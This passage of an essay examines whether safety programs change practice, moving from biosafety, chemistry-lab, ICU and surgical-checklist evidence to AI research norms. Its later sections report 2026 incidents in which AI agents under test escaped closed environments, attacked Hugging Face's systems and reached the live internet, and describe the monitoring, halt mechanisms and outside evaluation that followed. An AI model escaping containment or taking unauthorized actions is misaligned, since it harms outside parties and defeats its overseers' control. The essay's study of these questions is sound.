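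Assessors also audited the laboratories in 2017 and a year later, and the average score rose from 25 to 45 percent. The audit covered formal compliance, such as having a safety manual, and some actual practice. But the program also included new equipment and national guidelines, so a laboratory could improve its score without changing its habits. The study had no comparison laboratories, and outside experts helped with the first audit, while national officials did the second.

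Qin, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory*, showed 188 workers from 35 laboratories in Chengdu, China, pairs of imaginary inspection schemes and asked which scheme in each pair would make them more willing to follow the safety rules. In the least demanding scheme, the laboratory's director inspected at a fixed time every week, with no feedback or consequences. In the best one, a member of the safety committee inspected once a month at a random time, emailed the results to each worker and sent those who did badly for retraining.

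The study reports that the better scheme would raise compliance from 26 to 75 percent. However, these figures are the chance that a worker would prefer each scheme to one of average appeal. They reflect stated attitudes, and a worker could prefer the better scheme and still break the rules under both. The study estimates that adding retraining accounted for about half the gap between the two schemes, and the emailed feedback for about a quarter.

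### Why it is hard to count infections

None of these three studies shows that a program reduced infections or accidents. That would be difficult to show, partly because known infections are rare. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report incidents. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 confirmed exposures and two suspected infections that year. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections over six years.

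Suppose Canada introduced a national training program and recorded five infections in the next six years, when the usual number is nine. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about 12 percent of the time, so what looks like a large improvement could be luck. A program in ten laboratories would be far less likely to show an effect.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a larger collection of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. Staff made procedural errors in 69 percent of them, which suggests training could help, but we still can't calculate an accident rate without knowing how much work the laboratories did. Such lists are also incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes this partly to self-reporting, and *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites an older finding that only 64 percent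 of reports of laboratory infections had been published.

A successful safety program can increase the number of recorded accidents. If a laboratory has 20 accidents a year and staff report half of them, 10 go on record. If a program then cuts accidents to 15 and persuades staff to report 80 percent, 12 go on record, although the laboratory has become safer. Punishing people for accidents could lower the number on record while the laboratory becomes more dangerous.

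For some pathogens, regular blood tests would reveal unreported infections, as they did among Paul Berg's staff in 1973. Otherwise, researchers could count accidents only in laboratories where they had separately checked how many go unreported.

### After a fatal fire

University chemistry laboratories face looser rules than laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), spilled a chemical that ignites in air. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and her clothes caught fire, and she died 18 days later.

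State investigators concluded that Sangji hadn't received adequate training. They also found that the university's safety office knew researchers in virtually all its laboratories routinely worked without lab coats, and regarded this "as part of the culture". Prosecutors charged the university and Sangji's supervisor, Patrick Harran. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) describes the case as the first criminal one against a professor over laboratory safety. The university settled in 2012 and agreed to stricter practices on all its campuses. Harran settled in 2014, agreeing to community service and a $10,000 payment to a burn center.

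UCLA had begun its reforms within weeks of the fire. Inspectors found that eleven chemistry laboratories had been storing water-reactive chemicals directly under emergency showers, and nobody had noticed for more than a decade. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) reports that the number of completed safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, and that inspections more than quadrupled. Researchers resisted at first. They often didn't know the safety rules, and the inspectors didn't understand the experiments, so the university hired new inspectors with research experience, some with doctorates in chemistry.

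Unannounced visits measured actual practice, not just how much training and inspection the university did. In late 2010, inspectors visited 255 laboratory groups and found 124 violations, or 49 per 100 groups. In 2012, they made 898 visits and found 67 violations, or 7 per 100 visits. Lab coat violations fell from 7 per 100 groups to below 1.

Those are large improvements, though Gibson and colleagues helped run the program and had no comparison university. The unannounced visits also began almost two years after the fire, so they don't measure how much researchers had already changed. Some laboratories became safer simply because researchers had to write a safety procedure for every hazardous chemical they kept, and several threw out the ones they no longer used. Gibson and colleagues write that the effect on accidents "has yet to be established".

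Galasso and colleagues tested whether safety rules slow research down, as many scientists believe, using the publications of 592 chemistry laboratories at the University of California from 2004 to 2017. They compared laboratories that do experiments with those that do only theory or computing, which the new rules hardly affected. After 2008, the experimental laboratories published about 3 percent fewer papers a year relative to the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

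At UCLA, the few laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily cut back on flammable chemicals and on hazardous ones they hadn't used before. This is independent evidence that practice changed, but it doesn't show whether the rules or the prosecution caused the change, because fear of liability rose at the same time. The small effect on publications suggests that the safety measures hampered research less than many researchers had feared.

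Surveys of scientists elsewhere are less encouraging. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* describes a survey of about 2,400 scientists that UCLA commissioned with the publisher of *Nature*. In it, 86 percent thought their laboratory was safe, but almost half had been injured at work. More than a quarter of junior researchers had hidden an injury from their supervisor or not reported it. Only 12 percent of junior researchers said safety took priority over everything else, compared with 36 percent of senior scientists. Respondents most often named "time and hassle" and "apathy" as the obstacles to improvement.

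The survey's sample wasn't random, and most of the injuries were minor. But junior researchers spent more time at the bench than senior ones, so they probably knew more about what happened there. They were more likely than senior researchers to say that people worked alone every day.

*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) uses the same survey to compare academia with industry. Sixty-six percent of academic researchers said they consistently wore lab coats, compared with 87 percent in industry. Both figures may be too high, since people know they are supposed to wear lab coats.

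Ménard and Trant found no evidence of fundamental change in academic chemistry in the decade after Sangji's death. They also found that nobody had collected the accident data needed to detect such a change, so some universities may have made real progress. Journals had done little to make safety a norm. A study they cite found that only 8 percent of 726 chemistry journals required authors to mention safety. Papers in its sample mentioned especially hazardous compounds 107 times, but only one article gave a warning.

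### Infections in intensive care

Hospitals are easier to study because harm is more common there and they already record much of it. Intensive care patients often have a catheter, a thin tube that delivers drugs into a large vein but can let bacteria into the blood. In 2004, researchers began a program to prevent infections from these catheters in 103 intensive care units in Michigan.

The program had technical and cultural parts. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use sterile drapes and remove catheters that were no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each unit's team included a senior manager, a doctor, a nurse and an infection specialist, and the team leaders got coaching and met colleagues from across the state twice a year.

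Infections fell by 66 percent within 18 months, and the median unit reported none. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that a similar program in 192 Spanish units halved the risk. Neither figure comes from a randomized comparison, so other improvements in care could have contributed.

From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat the success with a program called Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60 percent. But groups of units joined the program at different times, so its evaluators, Julian Bion and colleagues, could compare units that had received the training with units still waiting for it. Infections were also falling in the waiting units, and the decline didn't speed up once they were trained. Without this comparison, Matching Michigan would have looked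 almost as successful as the original program.

One explanation is that the program added little to an existing trend, since the health service had been campaigning against hospital infections for years. Another is that the waiting units had heard what Michigan did and copied it, in which case the comparison would hide a real effect. The same thing can happen in a trial when a new norm spreads from treated people to untreated ones.

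Observers who spent time in the units found more support for the first explanation. *Explaining Matching Michigan* classifies 11 of the 17 participating units it studied as "Low Impact", where the main or only response to the program was to set up a data collection system. Staff in two units outside the program also knew and widely used the recommended precautions. Changes in measurement may have played a part too, because hospitals varied in how they detected and reported infections.

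A randomized trial does support the Michigan approach. In 2012, Jill Marsteller and colleagues reported results from 45 American intensive care units, some of which started the program earlier than others. Infections per 1,000 days of catheter use fell from 4.48 to 1.33 in the early group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the group still waiting. The early group began with a higher rate, so some of its fall may have been a return to its usual rate, but the waiting group's rate also fell further once it joined the program.

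The program can therefore work, at least where good practice isn't already common. Whether the cultural part mattered is harder to tell, because the trial tested the whole package and chlorhexidine kills bacteria whatever the staff believe. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to give some units only the supplies and instructions, and add the coaching and teamwork in others.

### The surgical checklist

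In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. For example, teams confirm the patient's identity and the operation before cutting, and count the instruments before the patient leaves the operating room. Eight hospitals around the world tried it, and *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47 percent and complications by 36 percent.

Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted one with the three months after, and found little change. The table also includes a Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues, in which surgical departments at two hospitals adopted the checklist in random order.

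| Study | Deaths without and with the checklist | Complications without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Norway, 2015 | 1.6% and 1.0% | 19.9% and 11.5% |

In Norway, the fall in complications was statistically significant, but the fall in deaths was not. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The odds of dying there probably changed by somewhere between a 20 percent fall and a 3 percent rise, so the checklist may have prevented some deaths, but nowhere near half of them.

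Lucian Leape, a prominent patient safety researcher, argued that the checklist failed in Ontario because many teams hadn't really used it. Hospitals reported their own compliance as almost complete, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon pausing to listen. The first eight hospitals had volunteered and had help from the researchers. Three months may also be too short for a surgical team to change how it works.

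Ontario also had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* found almost 30 percent lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital after it adopted the checklist, and suggests that the benefit may depend on how good care already is. But Ontario's low death rate can fully explain the result only if fewer of its remaining deaths were preventable.

The early study may have overestimated the benefit. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 later studies, found mixed results. One American study in the review compared nine outcomes, including deaths and infections after various kinds of surgery. Only the infection rate after bowel surgery clearly improved, and one improvement in nine comparisons could easily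 be due to chance.

Scotland had more success with a national program. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* links the checklist to a 37 percent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, based on data from all Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and other patients saw no similar improvement. But the checklist was part of a wider safety program, which may have caused some of the fall.

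The Norwegian and Scottish results make it likely that the checklist helps, but its true effect is probably well below 47 percent and depends on whether teams use it as intended. Ontario's reporting requirement could quickly produce formal compliance, but it couldn't make the members of a surgical team talk to one another.

### Do safety climate scores predict accidents?

Where accidents are too rare to count, managers often rely on safety climate questionnaires. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that the scores have some value. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues found that work groups with higher average scores tended to have fewer accidents. The correlation was about −0.39, which means that differences in climate account for about 15 percent of the variation in accidents between groups. For individual workers' own scores, the correlation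 was only about −0.14, which accounts for 2 percent. Averaging probably helps because it evens out differences in personality and mood.

Accidents may worsen an organization's safety climate, so a link between the two doesn't show that a better climate prevents accidents. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organization's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. Someone who has just seen a colleague hurt may well decide that management doesn't care about safety. But in an earlier meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found a consistent link only in studies that measured climate first and accidents afterward, which is the better design for testing whether climate predicts accidents.

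Climate scores are more closely related to what workers say about their behavior. The hospital study *Enhancing hospital safety* found a strong link between climate and safety performance but cautions that existing methods can't establish the cause. People who think well of their workplace may also think well of their own conduct. *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes* reports that some studies have found no link between climate and behavior.

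Incomplete reporting could also make the scores look less useful than they are. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites evidence that workers report a smaller share of their accidents where the climate is poor. Accident records would then make the worst workplaces look safer than they are, weakening the apparent link between climate and accidents.

Beus and colleagues compared different parts of safety climate and found that workers' views of how committed managers were to safety predicted injuries most reliably. A low score on this measure is a good reason to investigate a laboratory, but a high score is less informative if managers have made it a target, because staff then have a reason to give the answer their managers want.

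## Attempts to make safety a norm in AI research

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of them supported. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the list. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and the field should have a research culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency".

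For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) interviewed academics and others about the research culture clause. All of them agreed with it, but several doubted that anyone could put it into practice. Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought it would suit universities better than companies, because companies have to compete. John Havens, who ran an ethics program for an engineers' association, wanted a concrete next step. It is much harder to tell when a laboratory has failed to foster trust than when a researcher has breached a specific request, such as the one biologists made in 1974 for colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment.

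The Harvard professor Joshua Greene told Conn that the point was to get people committed "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". That incentive arrived within a few years. The leading companies began to withhold their methods once those methods became valuable, so they fell short on transparency, the part of the clause that is easiest to check. Shahar Avin, who studied existential risks, had told Conn that open publication seemed to be becoming a norm that put pressure on more secretive companies. The leading companies might have become secretive even sooner without the principles, but there is no sign of that.

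### GPT-2 and its imitators

OpenAI tried to set an example in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI called this a staged release and hoped it would start a discussion about when researchers should hold work back.

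Many researchers were annoyed and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping the model from people who could have studied its risks. By Merton's test, openness was the norm in 2019, and OpenAI had broken it.

Others could also copy the model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to OpenAI. OpenAI's example influenced at least one outsider, but a delay works only if everyone who can build the model agrees to wait.

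Meta partly followed the example in 2022 with its OPT language models, publishing the smaller ones but giving the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers who applied. Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI* reports that Meta drew on and cited the organization's 2021 recommendations for anticipating harm when publishing research. That is better evidence of influence than a list of signatures, though Meta might have restricted the model anyway. Meta restricted its first Llama model similarly in 2023, but someone leaked the weights within about two weeks. Meta then made Llama 2 widely available.

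OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and instead sold access through its own servers. This let the company watch for misuse and cut off customers responsible for it, but it also made money. Restricted access became common, though we can't tell how much of that came from GPT-2's example and how much from the business model.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the statement didn't commit them to any action.

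A statement like this could still change a norm if researchers had been underestimating how many colleagues shared their worries. Surveys suggest that the statement didn't change many private opinions, since the share of researchers who wanted safety to get more priority was almost the same in 2022 and late 2023. But it may have made people more willing to voice opinions they already held, which an anonymous survey wouldn't detect.

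Safety's share of conference papers jumped the year after the statement. However, ChatGPT had come out six months before the statement and gave researchers both a reason to worry and something to study. Safety research was also already growing. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of peer-reviewed papers that found the number of safety papers published each year had been rising since 2016, and that very few dealt explicitly with extinction.

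The statement's influence on governments is just as hard to isolate. The British government announced an international summit on AI safety the following month, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies to discuss AI's risks a week before the statement came out.

### Bringing people into the field

Other efforts aimed to draw more people into safety research. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries into questions that machine learning researchers could study with their usual methods. One was how to stop a program from earning a high score through a loophole without doing the task. Fellowships then paired newcomers with experienced researchers. Applications to one of the best known, MATS, rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI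 safety's insularity*.

Application numbers measure interest rather than effect, but the LessWrong count of conference papers gives a rough idea of what the specialist organizations and their funders contributed. Papers linked to one of them made up only about 15 percent of the growth in safety papers between 2019 and 2026. These groups may have had more influence indirectly, by training people who later moved to universities or by defining problems that others took up.

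Nobody seems to have measured how much safety fellowships increase the number of people who work on safety. Applicants already want to work on safety, so many former fellows might have entered the field anyway. Suppose 80 percent of fellows end up in the field, but so do 65 percent of the applicants who just missed a place. The program would then have added about 15 percentage points. MATS now turns away most of its applicants, so it could choose at random among the borderline ones and follow both those it admits and those it rejects for a few years.

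### An insular community

The safety community built its own institutions as it grew. The publication Transformer describes a network of nonprofits and training programs, many of which depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024. Researchers often post their work on the forum LessWrong instead of submitting it to conferences, and many of them share offices, friends and homes.

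Critics worry that a few ideas then dominate without enough scrutiny. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. One group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with studies from 50 years ago that claimed apes had learned language. They argued that in both cases, people who expected a result were likely to see it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly argues that the debate overlooks system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how organizations and machines cause accidents together.

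People inside the community share some of this concern. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, and one of the mistakes they named most often was being too insular. Several also hoped to spread a safety mindset through AI research. Insularity works against that hope, because a group that talks mainly to itself can reach its own tipping point without affecting anyone else.

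The criticism fits the conference papers of 2019 better than those of 2026, when most safety papers came from outside the specialist organizations, but it still applies to the few groups that check companies' work. Closeness also has advantages, such as speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

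### Calling it safety

If safety becomes prestigious, people have a reason to apply the label to work they would have done anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined this problem by comparing dozens of language models' scores for general ability with their results on safety benchmarks. The two were closely correlated on many of the benchmarks, so a company could report progress in safety just by building a more capable model.

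Such progress can be real, since a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. But companies want more capable models anyway, so this progress doesn't require a norm. A better sign that safety has gained priority is work that makes a model safer than equally capable ones, or that requires the company to give something up.

The publication Transformer uses "safety-washing" for a different practice, in which company leaders warn of catastrophe from AI and then present their own company as the responsible one that must build it first. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced "a much, much lower bar" in internal review than claims about its downsides. If this single anonymous account is accurate, OpenAI staff would have learned to avoid some of the most useful safety research.

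### Manheim's argument

In 2023 David Manheim, who studies policy on catastrophic risks, argued that safety culture is essential for AI but will be hard to build. He summarized the argument in *Safety Culture for AI is Important*.

He starts from the premise that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts a hazard-analysis method from engineering for use on AI products, similarly concludes that companies will adopt the method only if they already value safety enough to spend money on it. A consultant interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) complained that some organizations analyzed hazards mainly to placate newer staff.

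Some rules and precautions work even when the people following them don't support them. Researchers who resent a data-sharing rule still deposit usable files, and an antiseptic kills bacteria whether or not the nurse believes in it. The same is true of disconnecting a training computer from the internet, as long as someone does it properly. Culture matters more when people have to use judgment, such as deciding whether a strange result is worth stopping for.

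Manheim also thinks culture can transform whole industries. Nuclear power is a common example, but people discussing his post noted that the safety culture that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident later declined. Aviation is another, but *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that Boeing made unsafe design choices despite the industry's famous safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects to treating culture as a tool. Engineers can't install it, because it consists of what people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a captain. This is more a warning against expecting a training course to achieve Manheim's goal than an objection to the goal itself.

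He then lists the obstacles in AI. One is that safety cultures usually need agreement about the risks, which AI researchers don't have. But the biologists of 1974 disagreed about the risks of their work and still paused some experiments. Even people who think extinction is far-fetched can agree that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, shouldn't break into another company's computers.

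Another obstacle is that people stay careful when they see accidents or could get hurt themselves, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and mostly threaten other people. This argument was stronger in 2023. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorized actions online. Outsiders still suffered much of the harm, but the company lost time as a result.

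Manheim adds that safety cultures depend on routines, such as drills and checklists, that deal with familiar dangers. Most AI risks don't fit such routines, so he suggests deliberately trying to make systems fail, along with outside audits. Companies have since made other checks routine, such as scanning records of what AI agents did. But routines mostly catch the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

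Cultures are also hard to change once they have formed, and AI researchers took their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Yet AI companies gave up openness within a few years when it became expensive. Inertia may be less of an obstacle than money, which Manheim raises next. He writes that airlines and nuclear operators stop everything when they find a safety problem, while AI companies don't put safety ahead of profit.

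His last obstacle is that companies weren't hiring people who cared about safety culture. Training programs have since increased the supply of such people, and at least one company seems to have hired them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a "relatively strong" safety culture but considers it inadequate.

### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended part of its training.

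OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. The second was a reason to act under OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which had said since April 2025 that a model at that level needed safeguards while still in development. The incident probably mattered more at first, because the pause began in late July and OpenAI didn't conclude until August 7 that Astra might be at that level.

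OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that let its stronger models use tools. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By OpenAI's own estimate, monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, which is a real sacrifice.

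On September 20 another agent got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one failed because it relied on a false assumption, but the company could identify that assumption because it had stated it.

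Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient, and they clearly had a gap. It is unclear whether they made incidents rarer, because one incident in a month is too few to estimate a rate. Better monitoring can also increase the number of incidents a company notices, just as better reporting can make a laboratory look more dangerous.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", which leaves the company free to proceed with less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal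 use and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that a halt order can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI therefore changed its practice, at least by its own account. It is too early to know whether the change will last once the memory of the incidents fades.

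### Anthropic lets evaluators in

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised one risk rating, for misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that the risk was probably low. But it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, the low rating is little evidence about safety culture, and the main source of protection will weaken as the company builds more capable models.

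They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more evidence for a later pair of studies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research had been low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. The company said the information could have helped other developers move faster, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

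In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would get this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it also had to account for incidents of its own.

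Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside banks, but those examiners work for the government. The agency that scored DARPA's speech contests likewise had no stake in who won.

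Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor first needs a claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. AI companies rarely make such claims, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Independent evaluators would face the same difficulty.

Still, preparing for outside review had one clear effect before the new arrangements began. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models gained access to real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling files for METR's review, staff found a set of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

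### Accidents, law or conviction?

| Change | What came just before | Did a law or written rule call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | A serious incident | Partly, the company's own 2025 framework |
| OpenAI's second pause | Another incident | Its safety case no longer held |
| Anthropic's wider search of its records | Preparing files for METR | No |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Incidents at both companies | Anthropic called its own step unilateral |
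| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | New rules in California and the EU | Yes |

Accidents best explain the timing of the pauses. The law had more effect on the documents companies write. OpenAI says it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the new requirements. Twelve companies had already published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and lawmakers have since made such documents part of reporting rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria to see what they commit companies to do, though even a perfect grade would be evidence only of formal compliance.

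Conviction is harder to detect because a company that believes in safety acts much like one that fears a lawsuit or embarrassment. The best evidence would be an expensive precaution that a company took before any accident and without legal pressure. OpenAI's monitoring doesn't qualify, since the company extended it to all risky training only after the July incident. But conviction may affect how a company responds to an accident. A company with no safety staff and no written framework could have fixed the fault and carried on.

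Anthropic appears to favor restraint but to be unwilling to practice it alone. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. A laboratory that slows down by itself may only lose its lead, which could explain what looks like hypocrisy. OpenAI has been explicit about this problem. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company might do so if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its late-2026 proposal that all leading developers prove their safeguards work before passing agreed limits.

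Bicchieri's definition requires that people prefer to follow a rule if enough others do, and both companies say roughly this about themselves. But neither yet has good reason to expect the other to follow the rule. Outside evaluators could help if their reports let each company see what its rivals do, but redactions make that harder. The companies also want governments to step in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Accidents may therefore lead to laws as well as pauses, though a company that has already paid for safeguards also gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them too.

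### When agents do the research

All these efforts were designed for human researchers, but AI agents now do part of the research. OpenAI monitors coding agents that work inside the company, and it expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

Norms influence researchers who care what their colleagues expect and how they will react, whereas an AI agent's behavior depends on its training, its instructions and what its surroundings allow it to do. If staff instruct an agent to document every experiment, it may do so even when no one else in the field does. Agents could also make careful work quicker and easier, and a practice that takes less effort needs fewer early followers before it spreads. But a company racing its competitors may use the time saved to run more experiments.

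Norms among human staff still govern what they delegate, what access they give an agent, and whether they stop a job when an alarm goes off. These norms can't govern every action an agent takes, because there are too many. In Anthropic's wider search, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million records, and the company had its model Claude review them. At one minute per record and 2,000 hours a year, one person would have needed about 77 years. A norm of checking agents' work can only mean that researchers check a sample and decide how far to trust the AI system that reviews the rest.

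Using agents to run experiments also means that fewer people see the details. Any junior researcher running experiments might notice a problem and object, if the laboratory's culture allows it. A company could train its agents to raise concerns and require staff to answer them, but staff would have to be willing to lose time over warnings from agents that are often wrong.
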